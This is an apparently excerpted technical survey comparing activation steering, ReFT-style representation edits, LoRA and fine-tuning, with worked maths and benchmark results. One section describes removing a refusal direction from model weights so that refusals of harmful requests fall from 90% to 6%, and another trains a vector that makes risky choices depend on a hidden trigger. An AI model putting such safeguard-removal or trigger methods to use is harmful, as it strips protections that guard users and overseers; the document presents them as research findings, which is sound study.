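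A random direction has no particular connection to translation or arithmetic, so a good score doesn't show that an edit works through the model's own representation of the task. The directions that DiReFT and LoRA learned also had little connection to the tasks. The researchers tested how well a hidden representation's position along a direction predicted whether the prompt contained the relevant concept. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across layers was 96% for the computed directions, 71% for LoRA's, 69% for DiReFT's and 66% for random ones. Methods with similar scores on the target task can also have different side effects. DiReFT and LoRA sometimes caused severe drops on other tasks, which the new method mostly avoided.

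Matching LoRA also doesn't show whether training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.8% of the GSM8K problems before training and about 67% after training with either method. The grader reads the number after a set marker or, if the marker is missing, the last number in the text. An untrained model that solves a problem but then keeps generating other numbers gets no credit. Training could have raised the score by teaching the model to stop after its answer or by improving its arithmetic, and DiReFT and LoRA would score equally well in either case.

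## Can an edit to hidden states be rewritten as a weight change?

Only some edits to hidden states can be rewritten exactly as a weight change. This depends mainly on whether the edit acts at every token position and whether it acts before or after a layer adds its output to the residual stream.

### A constant vector is a bias

Suppose an intervention adds the same vector v to a layer's output at every position. The layer's last step is its MLP, which ends by multiplying a vector m by a matrix W_d and adding a bias b_d. If x is the residual stream just before the MLP, then

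layer output = x + W_d m + b_d

and the edited output is x + W_d m + (b_d + v). Changing the bias in the model's file from b_d to b_d + v therefore gives exactly the same output on every text.

For this reason, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as a change of bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) says that weights cannot absorb a constant offset, but the two papers differ only in wording. Glass and colleagues mean weight matrices, which always map a zero vector to zero and so can't add a constant. Llama models have no bias where the steering vector is added, so their files would need one extra vector for each edited layer.

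Adding a vector to the hidden states is equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is added at every token position. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs only after the user's prompt, whereas a bias change would also affect how the model processes the prompt.

### LoReFT is an extra linear layer

No bias can reproduce LoReFT, because its edit depends on the input. But if LoReFT acts at every position, we can collect the terms that multiply h:

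h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The right-hand side has the form Mh + c, where M is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector, which is what an ordinary linear layer computes. In the earlier three-number example, R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5. The rows of M are (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and c is (0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying (3, 1, 2) by M gives (1, 1, 2), and adding c gives (1.5, 1, 2), the same result as before.

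The next step would be to merge this extra layer into the one before it. Applying M and c to the layer's output gives

Mx + (M W_d)m + (M b_d + c)

The last two terms are easy to store in the weights by replacing W_d with M W_d and b_d with M b_d + c. Mx can't be stored this way in a standard transformer, because x reaches the layer's output along the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the MLP and has no matrix to change. The MLP would have to produce the missing Mx − x itself, and its nonlinear computation can usually only approximate that.

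Building M into all the later layers doesn't generally work either, because those layers rescale each vector to a standard size before using it, and M can change the size. In the example, M also destroys information, since the first number of the result no longer depends on the first number of h.

Moving the edit slightly removes the difficulty. If LoReFT acts on the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, x is not involved and everything folds into W_d and b_d. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, derive the resulting weight change:

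ΔW_d = Rᵀ(W − R)W_d

When LoReFT acts before the skip connection, the equivalent weight change is a product of two thin matrices, so LoReFT is a restricted form of LoRA, plus a bias. Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as acting at this location. However, the example code in *ReFT* attaches the intervention to the output of the whole block, after the skip connection, where the edit can't be folded exactly into the weights.

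One edit folds exactly even with the skip connection in place. To remove a direction e (a vector of length 1) from the residual stream, Glass and colleagues change every matrix W_out that writes to the stream:

W_out' = W_out − e eᵀW_out

These matrices are the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers. After the change, none of them can write anything along e, so the skip connections carry nothing along e. In LoReFT's terms, this is the rank-1 edit with R = eᵀ, W = 0 and b = 0, applied wherever the model writes to the residual stream.

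### Weights cannot pick out a position

An edit to hidden states at chosen positions generally cannot be rewritten exactly as a fixed weight change. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so if two positions hold the same vector h and the intervention changes only one of them, no function of h alone can reproduce the difference. As *ReFT* points out, weight-based methods therefore modify every token.

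Fine-tuning can sometimes approximate an edit to the hidden state of a prompt's last token. That token is often a formatting marker, and its hidden representation may be distinctive enough for trained weights to recognize it. Some edits made before the first layer can be rewritten exactly. Adding a vector wherever a particular word appears is the same as changing that word's row in the embedding table. This doesn't work for an edit to whichever token comes last in the prompt, because no single row corresponds to that position.

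### The first-order comparison

So far the question has been whether an edit and a weight change can match exactly. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how closely they match when both are small. They analyse the gated MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

W_g and W_u are matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Write a_g for W_g h, a_u for W_u h, and φ′ for the slope of φ. If steering changes the MLP's input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

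W_d [ φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

If fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [ φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]

Both formulas are first-order, so they leave out effects that depend on the square of the change. The bracketed parts have the same structure. Steering can imitate changes to W_g and W_u if some Δh makes W_g Δh close to ΔW_g h and W_u Δh close to ΔW_u h. The extra term (ΔW_d)m comes from changing the MLP's last matrix, and steering at the input produces no directly corresponding term.

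The difficulty appears even when every quantity is a single number. Let W_g = 1, W_u = 3, W_d = 2, and let φ leave its input unchanged. For h = 1, m is 3 and the output is 6. Raising W_d by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising h by 0.025 adds about the same amount. For h = 2, m is 12, so the same change to W_d adds 1.2, but raising h by 0.025 adds only about 0.6. A fixed steering vector can't match the weight change on both inputs, but an edit proportional to h can. This is one reason LoReFT and DiReFT come closer to fine-tuning than a fixed vector does.

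Adila and Cooper add a geometric argument that steering at the input can produce only outputs in the range of W_d, so it cannot reproduce any part of (ΔW_d)m outside that range. This limit may rarely matter, because W_d usually has more columns than rows and can then produce outputs in any direction. It is harder for one trained edit to supply the right Δh for every token.

Editing after the MLP avoids the problem, since the edit can then supply (ΔW_d)m. But an edit to the MLP's output still depends only on that output. If W_d were zero, the MLP would produce the same vector for every input, and the edit could only add a constant. Adila and colleagues therefore edit after the whole block, where the skip connection has been added to the MLP's output, so the edit can depend on both. They also report that MLP outputs account for only 40–70% of the size of a block's output in a small Llama model.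 This supports their choice of location only indirectly, because it measures the size of the outputs rather than how much fine-tuning changes them.

### Each can do something the other can't

Adila and colleagues also prove that the two methods differ in what they can express. In their simplified layer, the output is x + W₂F(x), where F is the fixed nonlinear part of the MLP. Fine-tuning W₂ changes the contribution of F(x) but not the x carried by the skip connection. A linear edit after the block can change both, but it must apply one matrix to their sum.

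Suppose a layer computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. It turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. We want it to keep turning 1 into 2 but turn −1 into −3.

- Fine-tuning gives x + αReLU(x). The result for −1 stays at −1, whatever α is.
- Steering gives β(x + ReLU(x)). The input 1 requires β = 1, while −1 requires β = 3.
- Doing both gives β(x + αReLU(x)), which works with β = 3 and α = −1/3.

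The proof covers restricted versions of both methods. It holds F fixed, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the matrices inside F and the attention before it. It also allows only linear edits. If the edit could be any function, steering could always reproduce fine-tuning by adding, at each layer, the difference between the fine-tuned model's hidden representation and the original's. Adila and colleagues call this ideal edit the oracle and use it as a theoretical target. Because the oracle can reproduce any effect of fine-tuning, freezing the weights does little to restrict the model's behavior unless the edit is also limited.

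A LoRA and a post-block edit mostly learned the same changes when trained together. Forcing them into perpendicular directions sometimes improved accuracy slightly. On GSM8K, the combination scored 38.8 with Qwen3 4B, compared with 38.3 for a LoRA of roughly the same total size. With Llama-3.2 1B, it scored 31.1, slightly below LoRA alone. The functions that only the combination can express seem to matter little on these tests.

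### How close the scores come

Adila and colleagues trained low-rank edits after every block and compared them with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks covering commonsense, maths and long inputs. The trained parameters amounted to 0.04% of the model's parameter count, and the edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the four models.

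| Model | Post-block edit | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the other two methods. The paper says that post-block edits consistently outperform LoRA, but on Qwen3 4B LoRA scored 1.7 points higher.

The large gap to ReFT probably has little to do with the form of the edit. These post-block edits were linear and used DiReFT's formula without the constant b, so LoReFT at the same rank can express all of them. The positions edited, the starting values and the training settings are more likely causes. The location may also have differed, since Adila and Cooper's explainer puts ReFT on the MLP's output. If the experiments did the same, they did not test ReFT as its creators published it. The gap disappeared in a separate instruction-following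 test on Llama-3.1 8B, where ReFT applied at every layer won 10.96% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the linear post-block edit won 11.00%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point.

In their explainer, Adila and Cooper also replaced the oracle with its best linear approximation. This approximation matched the fine-tuned model's output probabilities about as poorly as ReFT did, or worse. Yet linear edits trained directly on the task reached nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning, which suggests that they solve the task somewhat differently than fine-tuning does.

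### One formula for vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues start from a single linear step inside the model, which computes Wh + b. They write every intervention on it as

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. A steering vector changes only b. LoRA changes only W, by a low-rank amount, and fine-tuning the step directly can change both. In each case the effect on the next representation is to add m₁ΔW h + m₂Δb.

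The researchers compared the methods using pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measured preference as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They measured utility, their term for the ability to write a sensible answer at all, as the combined probability of the pair. If the favourable review has probability 0.02 and the unfavourable one 0.01, the preference score is log 2, or about 0.69. Halving both probabilities leaves the preference unchanged but lowers the utility.

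They then varied the strength of vectors, LoRA and fine-tuned MLP matrices in Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For all three, preference first changed in proportion to strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero and fell as the intervention grew in either direction. The researchers suggest that strong interventions of any kind push hidden representations outside the region that later layers can handle.

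These results are evidence against the idea that steering degrades a model in a way that weight changes don't. But the methods aren't interchangeable, because LoRA's effect varies with the hidden state h, unlike a steering vector's, and the formula has no term for choosing which token positions to edit.

### When a weight change acts like a steering vector

A weight change can also be converted into a vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply a trained LoRA change by a strength s and calculate how a hidden representation starts to move as s rises from zero. The direction depends on the input, so they average it over many examples to get a steering vector.

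This introduces two kinds of error. The LoRA's real effect may not be linear in s, and the bound on that error grows with the square of s. Averaging also discards differences between inputs. If a LoRA shifts one representation by (2, 0.1) and another by (2, −0.1), the average, (2, 0), approximates both well. If the shifts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is zero, so the vector has no effect.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found LoRAs close to the first kind. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses its fine-tuning data to answer kinds of questions that the data didn't contain. For example, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked it for the city's real name. In another task, they trained it to consistently choose either risky or safe options,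 then asked whether it was a risk-taker.

A rank-64 LoRA on one layer's MLP was often enough. For each task, the researchers recorded what the best such LoRA added to the MLP's output at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along one line, so training had produced something close to a single steering direction, although a rank-64 change can add vectors in 64 independent directions.

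The researchers then averaged these additions and used the result as a steering vector. On a task about identifying an unnamed function, the vector worked in early layers, though less reliably than the LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, function and location tasks.

The researchers added some of the vectors only at certain tokens, whereas a bias applies at every token. For the function and city tasks, they added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename, and for the risk task, only at the last token before the answer. The 40 additions also lay along the same line but may have differed in length or sign. The experiments support the view that these LoRAs acted mainly along one direction, sometimes under conditions that a bias can't express.

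Even a vector that is always present can produce conditional behaviour. In a further task, the model had to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added at the last token every time learned this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The researchers found evidence that the vector changed what the last token attends to, so that the trigger, when present, had an effect. When they restored the original attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. The edit was constant, and the frozen model supplied the condition. (Neither the vector nor LoRA got the model to report that it had a trigger.)

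Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents concepts such as riskiness, and that both kinds of training find the existing representation. But for the function task, vectors from different training runs pointed in quite different directions, and none was close to the difference between the model's activations on the real function's name and on the codename. If training does find an existing representation, many different vectors must be able to activate it.

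### Steering written into the weights

Glass and colleagues tested a steering edit written into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated the direction associated with refusing requests and changed the matrices, as described above, to remove all or part of it. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

They then fine-tuned all the weights on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61%, but fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit across all the experiments. The models had started refusing again through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

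Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the refusal rate at 7%. The two experiments also differed in data and settings, so they don't show that reinforcement learning generally disturbs edits less. An edit that shortened answers kept more of its effect than the refusal edit under OpenOrca training, probably because little in the data counteracted it.

The refusal edit was still in the weights after the OpenOrca training, so someone who inspected them might have concluded that the models would comply. Inspecting the weights was a poor way to predict the models' behaviour, even though the edit had initially corresponded exactly to a change in behaviour.

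### What "no weight change" describes

"No weight change" accurately and usefully describes how the edit is stored, since deleting the intervention restores the original model exactly. Glass and colleagues recommend steering while the model runs, where possible, because people can then recompute the vector after fine-tuning. A LoRA kept separate from the weights offers most of the same benefits. Merging it into the weights avoids extra computation, whereas an inserted component such as LoReFT adds some each time it acts.

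Hidden-state edits and weight changes also differ in function. An intervention can act at one position and leave the rest alone, and an edit after the block can change what the skip connection carries. A single vector is much more limited than a trained matrix. Ostermann and colleagues have reasons to treat steering as its own kind of adaptation. But these differences concern where an edit acts and what it can compute, and they would remain if someone saved the same operation in the model's file as an extra layer with a rule for choosing positions.

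Adding a constant vector is the clearest test. Suppose one developer adds a vector v to a frozen model's hidden states while it runs, and another adds v to the corresponding bias in the saved weights. Only the second developer has changed the weights, but the two models give identical answers to every prompt. If the first developer's success is evidence that the model already had the ability, then the second developer's success is too.

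## Does it matter how many positions are edited, and how?

The number of edited positions affects how well an intervention works and how much it disturbs a model's other abilities. But it is a poor guide to how much the intervention itself contributes, because a trained edit at one position can contain a lot of information, while a simple steering vector may act at hundreds of positions.

### How an edit to the prompt reaches the answer

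Attention carries the edit forward to later positions. At each layer, the model turns the hidden representation at every position into a key, which affects how much attention later positions pay to it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. The model computes the prompt's keys and values once and stores them in the key-value cache. If an intervention changes the representation at a prompt position after layer 10, that position's keys and values change from layer 11 upwards. Each new token of the answer then draws on the altered entries, even though the intervention ran only once, before the answer began.

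An edit to the last prompt position can also affect the answer more directly, because the model predicts the answer's first token from that position's final hidden representation. The rest of the answer then depends partly on that token.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, give ReFT's best setting as the first seven and last seven tokens of the prompt. Across 32 layers, that makes 14 × 32 = 448 edited sites. Editing every token of a 500-token answer in the same layers would make 500 × 32 = 16,000. (Thirteen of the 448 sites have no effect on the answer. LoReFT edits a layer's output, and no attention follows the last layer, so an edit there matters only at the last prompt position.)

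The next table compares the number of edited sites with the number of trained parameters, for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 generating a 500-token answer. Edits in the same layer share parameters.

| Intervention | Edited sites | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-4 LoReFT, one layer, last prompt token | 1 | 32,772 |
| Trained vector, one layer, four prompt tokens | 4 | 4,096 |
| Rank-8 LoReFT, all layers, 14 prompt tokens | 448 | 2,097,408 |
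| Trained vector, one layer, every answer token | 500 | 4,096 |
| Rank-8 LoReFT, all layers, every answer token | 16,000 | 2,097,408 |

The emoji chatbot's intervention acts at a single site, but it has eight times as many trained parameters as the vector that acts at 500 sites.

### How many positions work best?

*ReFT* recommends editing several positions. It reports that editing only the first or last token was "always less optimal", while editing too many could slow training and lower the score. This practical advice comes from a search that also varied the rank, the layers and the learning rate, so it isn't a controlled comparison.

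The researchers' chosen LoReFT settings sometimes edit only one position. For MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they edit only the first token in both sizes of RoBERTa. The classification head reads that token's final representation, so an edit there acts directly on the vector that determines the label.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of positions more systematically. Their method applies the LoReFT formula at positions that seem influential in each layer. Some versions pick positions that attend strongly to themselves, and others pick positions that receive a lot of attention from the rest of the text. Llama-2 7B scored 14.6 on GSM8K before training. After training with one version of the method, it scored 29.6 with 14 edited positions per layer, 30.3 with 20 and 27.7 with 30. More than doubling the number of positions, from 14 to 30, changed the score by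 only about two points.

The choice of positions made a moderate difference. ReFT, which edits 14 fixed positions, scored 29.0, and the best version of the new method scored 32.8, while LoRA scored 36.7 at rank 8 and 38.5 at rank 64. But random positions averaged 26.8 over 11 runs, achieving about 85% of ReFT's improvement over the untrained model. When the selection rule found more influential positions than the method could edit, choosing among them at random scored 23.1, lower than any of those 11 runs. These results make it hard to credit the rule itself with much of the improvement.

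Huang and colleagues also varied the layers while keeping 14 positions in each:

| Edited layers | Edited sites | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 |
| First only | 14 | 24.9 |
| Last only | 14 | 22.7 |
| First 16 | 224 | 30.5 |
| Last 16 | 224 | 24.6 |
| All 32 | 448 | 29.6 |

Editing either half of the model involves the same number of sites and trained parameters, but the scores differ by six points, so depth itself matters. Editing only the first layer gave about two-thirds of the improvement from editing all 32. Editing only the last layer gained eight points, even though at most one layer of the frozen model can respond to the edit. That gain probably comes from something simple, such as the format of the answer, rather than better reasoning.

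### Vectors that act only on the prompt

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* always adds one vector at one layer and varies which token positions it is added to. It trains the vector's direction and strength together, whereas earlier methods usually required a search for the right strength after training. Each vector is trained on 72 examples for one AxBench concept. The table shows the best overall scores, out of 2, on ten concepts for each model. The prompts averaged between 13 and 21 tokens.

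| Where the vector acts | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First and last prompt token | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

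Editing four positions split between the start and end of the prompt worked best on all three models. Editing four positions at the start worked much less well. Editing the whole prompt was most effective at getting the concept into the answer, but it made the answers worse in other ways, which lowered the overall score. The differences between two, four and eight positions split across both ends were small, and with only ten concepts, they don't establish which number is best.

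The advantage persisted in a larger test of 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. With the standard loss, vectors applied to four prompt tokens scored 0.758, 0.859 and 1.049, while vectors applied throughout scored 0.736, 0.821 and 0.919. A preference loss like the one in RePS raised the prompt-only score on Qwen to 1.102, slightly above the 1.060 from asking for the concept in words.

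The difference in side effects was far larger. On a short version of GSM8K, Qwen solved 97% of the problems without steering, 78% with the prompt-only vector and 7% with the vector that acted throughout. For Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 79%, 51% and 11%. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and the prompt-only vector, which edited four tokens, had less influence over the smaller models' answers. Its overall steering score on Gemma-2 2B was 0.36, compared with 0.66 for the vector that acted throughout, but on Qwen it scored higher, at 1.04 against 0.75.

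Restricting the positions also changes the vector that training produces. The researchers report that vectors trained to edit a few prompt tokens point in different directions from those trained to edit the whole text, and that a whole-text vector doesn't work when it is simply moved to a few prompt tokens.

### Do long answers weaken the edit?

Answer length can't fully explain the weak arithmetic scores, although the ReFT researchers cite it as part of the reason. In their instruction-following experiment, LoReFT edited ten prompt tokens in each of four layers, or 40 sites, and beat full fine-tuning even though answers could run to 2,048 tokens. Arithmetic may be harder because a calculation can go wrong at any step, whereas a good opening may be enough to set the style of a long answer.

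*Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* gives a different explanation, that the edits change the model's representations too much. The researchers had a model trained with RED's scale-and-shift edits write the opening of a solution, then had the unmodified model finish it. The results were worse than when the unmodified model solved the problem alone, and longer openings made them worse still. The researchers also found a direction in the hidden representations that encodes the size of numbers. Moving a representation far enough along this direction caused mistakes in four-digit addition, and many of the trained edits moved it that far. The researchers argue that these disturbances accumulate as the model writes. Confused or forgotten numbers accounted for 18.4% of the errors they identified.

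One method trains on only the opening of each solution, edits only the first tokens of the answer and limits the size of the added vector. On Llama-3 8B, it raised the GSM8K score from 80.0 to 82.8 and the score on MATH500, a set of harder problems, from 40.4 to 42.7. When the edits continued through the whole answer, the GSM8K score was 80.4 and the MATH500 score was 37.6, which is lower than the original model's.

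Both explanations could be right, because they concern different methods. RED edits each token as the model generates it, so it can add a new disturbance every time, which LoReFT can't do because it acts only on the prompt. Editing every position doesn't always harm arithmetic, though. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues did so with DiReFT and matched LoRA on GSM8K.

### Why dependence on the input matters

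Position is only one way to restrict an edit. Another is to simplify the formula, as the ReFT researchers did in their arithmetic tests while keeping the positions, layers and nominal rank the same. These are the average scores again, now with the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Edit | Formula | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant vector | h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Set the subspace to a constant | h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
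| Full LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The subspace is the set of directions given by the rows of R. We can see how the formulas differ by applying each edit to the representations (3, 1, 2) and (7, 4, 2), again with R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5.

- Adding a constant vector gives (3.5, 1, 2) and (7.5, 4, 2).
- Setting the subspace to a constant gives (0.5, 1, 2) and (0.5, 4, 2).
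- Full LoReFT gives (1.5, 1, 2) and (4.5, 4, 2).

If a hidden state has two numbers and the edited subspace is the first, setting the subspace to a constant erases that number, whereas full LoReFT recalculates it from the second, so the edit performs a computation on the input. Each edit is only linear, but when LoReFT is applied in many layers, the frozen model's nonlinear steps come between the edits, and together they can compute more complicated functions.

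On the 13-billion-parameter model, setting the subspace to a constant came within 2.2 points of full LoReFT, so calculating new values from the input added fairly little. The comparison also favours the full formula, partly because it has twice as many trained parameters. The constant-vector version is less flexible than its parameter count suggests, because Rᵀb is a single vector however many rows R has. The researchers also reused the training settings they had chosen for full LoReFT, and retuning could matter a great deal, as it did for the single trained vector on AxBench.

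An edit's position can also determine whether it depends on the question. In models such as LLaMA, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden representations of a prompt's first tokens can't reflect a question that comes later. If every prompt opens with the same seven tokens, LoReFT makes the same edits there for every problem. Only the edits at the 224 sites at the end of the prompt, out of 448 in total, can then vary with the question.

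*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* presents JoLA, a method that selects attention heads instead of token positions. Heads are the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. If z is a head's output, JoLA changes it to

(1 + g₁m) ⊙ z + g₂a

where m and a are trained vectors and ⊙ again multiplies number by number. The gates g₁ and g₂ lie between 0 and 1. Training penalizes open gates, which leaves many heads unedited. An intervention can therefore be restricted to a few components and still act on every token. In the researchers' tests, adding a vector helped more than scaling, although only the scaling part depends on the input. This doesn't contradict the LoReFT results, because scaling can't move information from one coordinate to another.

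With 200 training examples per task, JoLA raised Llama-3.1 8B's average on commonsense questions from 53.7 to 70.6, ahead of LoRA at 66.6 and ReFT at 66.0. Some of the gains on smaller models evidently came from learning to reply with one of the permitted answers. Llama-3.2 1B rose from 2% before training to 49% afterwards on WinoGrande, where questions have two options and guessing should score about 50%. There is no sign that the model could tell which answer was right.

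### Are few edited positions better evidence?

If an intervention edits two positions and the model starts solving problems it used to fail, the ability may not come from the frozen weights, even though they do all the processing everywhere else.

This reasoning is partly sound. A prompt-only edit doesn't run while the model writes its answer, so it can't correct a mistake halfway through a calculation. If the edit is also a constant vector, it is the same for every problem, so the frozen model has to do all the problem-specific computation.

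But editing only a few positions doesn't limit what the edit contains. Even a single vector in a model of width 4,096 has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which may hold information from the training examples. *ReFT* describes a vector that makes a model recite a long passage of text when added at one prompt position.

To test whether position count matters as evidence, researchers would have to vary it alone. When positions share parameters, editing more of them adds sites but no trained numbers. Adding layers increases both. A higher rank adds trained numbers and lets the edit change more directions at each site, without adding sites. Removing W from LoReFT halves the trained numbers and stops the edit from calculating new values from the input. Huang and colleagues' experiments on positions come close to isolating position count, but they measure accuracy, which doesn't show where the ability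 came from.

Ranking the evidence by edited sites alone can even put it in the wrong order. The averaged steering vector of Panickssery and colleagues acts at 500 sites during a 500-token answer but contains no numbers fitted by gradient descent. LoReFT on 14 prompt tokens acts at 448 sites and contains two million such numbers. If both made the same new ability appear, the steering vector would be the better evidence that the model already had it, despite acting at more sites.

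## What happens when we know in advance whether the ability is there?

Researchers can test the inference that a frozen model had a hidden ability by setting up cases in which they know whether it did. The inference fails in both directions. Small trained additions have given frozen networks abilities they had never learned, and steering has failed to bring out abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden.

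### Training only the biases of a random network

A network whose weights are random numbers has learned nothing. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, asked what such a network can do if its weights stay frozen and training adjusts only its biases. Their simplest network has one hidden layer:

y(x) = Σ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢx + bᵢ)

The sum runs over the hidden units. Bᵢ holds the weights from the input x to unit i, Aᵢ holds the weights from unit i to the output, and bᵢ is the unit's bias. φ can be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A and B are random, and training can change only b.

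The theorem covers any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. For any error above zero and any probability below 1, if the hidden layer is wide enough, then with at least that probability there are biases that bring the random network within that error of the function on every input.

1. A small ordinary network, with all its weights and biases chosen freely, can approximate the function. Mathematicians have known this for decades.
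2. Each random unit has a small chance of nearly matching a given unit of the small network. A wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain a near copy of every one.
3. A large negative bias makes a unit output zero for every input. Switching off all the other units this way leaves only the near copy of the small network.

Suppose the function is |x| for x between −1 and 1, and the random layer contributes ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and −0.8 × ReLU(0.6x + 0.1). The first two terms add up to |x|, and the third introduces an error. If training changes the third unit's bias from 0.1 to −1 without changing any weights, then 0.6x − 1 is negative throughout the range and the network outputs exactly |x|.

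A constant steering vector v is also a kind of bias, but it has less freedom than the theorem requires. Adding v to the residual stream shifts the inputs to the next MLP's hidden units by roughly Wv, where W is the MLP's first weight matrix. An MLP usually has several times more hidden units than v has entries, so v can't set all their biases independently.

The researchers also tested the idea on seven image tasks. Each task involved sorting small greyscale pictures into ten classes, and the pictures showed handwritten digits, clothing or characters from various scripts. One network with 32,000 hidden units kept the same random weights for all seven tasks and learned a separate set of 32,000 biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which has about 25 million adjustable numbers. It was significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of cursive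 Japanese characters. The scores come from images outside the training set, so memorization can't explain them.

Another experiment, on handwritten digits, tested whether switching units off is enough. With 10,000 random units, training that could only turn each unit on or off reached 91.9% accuracy and left about 4,500 on. Training the biases reached 93.4%.

Although the near copy of the small network was among the random units from the start, it is more informative to say that the training data determined which units to use than to call the ability latent. Specifying one set of 4,500 units out of 10,000 takes about 9,900 bits, and before training, nothing in the network distinguished a set that recognizes digits from one that recognizes clothing. If containing the right units were enough to make an ability latent, a wide enough random network would have a latent ability to compute every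 continuous function, and we would learn nothing about a network by calling its ability latent.

A better objection is that the random layer might have to be impractically wide. By the proof's estimate, imitating a network with just three hidden units could take a random layer of 8.34 trillion units. Williams and colleagues say that this greatly exaggerates the width needed in practice, and they treat the theorem only as a proof that suitable biases exist. The image experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem because they used 32,000 units, which is an ordinary size.

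The frozen weights still matter at any fixed width. In a separate test, the researchers trained the biases of a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, to generate a repeating wave. This worked only if the frozen random weights were large enough. With smaller weights, the network produced the first peak and then went flat.

### Trained prompts on untrained transformers

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ran a similar test on small transformers. They froze the model's weights and trained soft prompts, which are vectors placed in front of the input's token embeddings. A soft prompt resembles a ReFT edit, except that it adds new positions before the first layer instead of changing existing ones.

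The transformers had a single attention layer and predicted coin flips. The researchers trained six vectors of 128 numbers each, 768 in all, on 256,000 sequences of 50 flips. In one task, each sequence came from a coin with a different probability of heads, and every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The best possible prediction for the next flip is then

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

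In another task, each sequence came from one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 80% of the time. On both tasks, the soft prompt brought a transformer with random weights close to the best possible predictions, though a gap remained.

The predictions got worse rapidly after 50 flips, the length used in training. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal memory. The transformer's design probably contributed to the success, because attention averages over earlier positions even when its weights are random, and the first task mostly requires an average of the earlier flips.

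Language seems to be harder. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers trained prefixes to test what information GPT-2 encodes, and repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights as a check. On the random model, the method did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Even to match that baseline, the prefix apparently had to learn from the training data which answer was most common.

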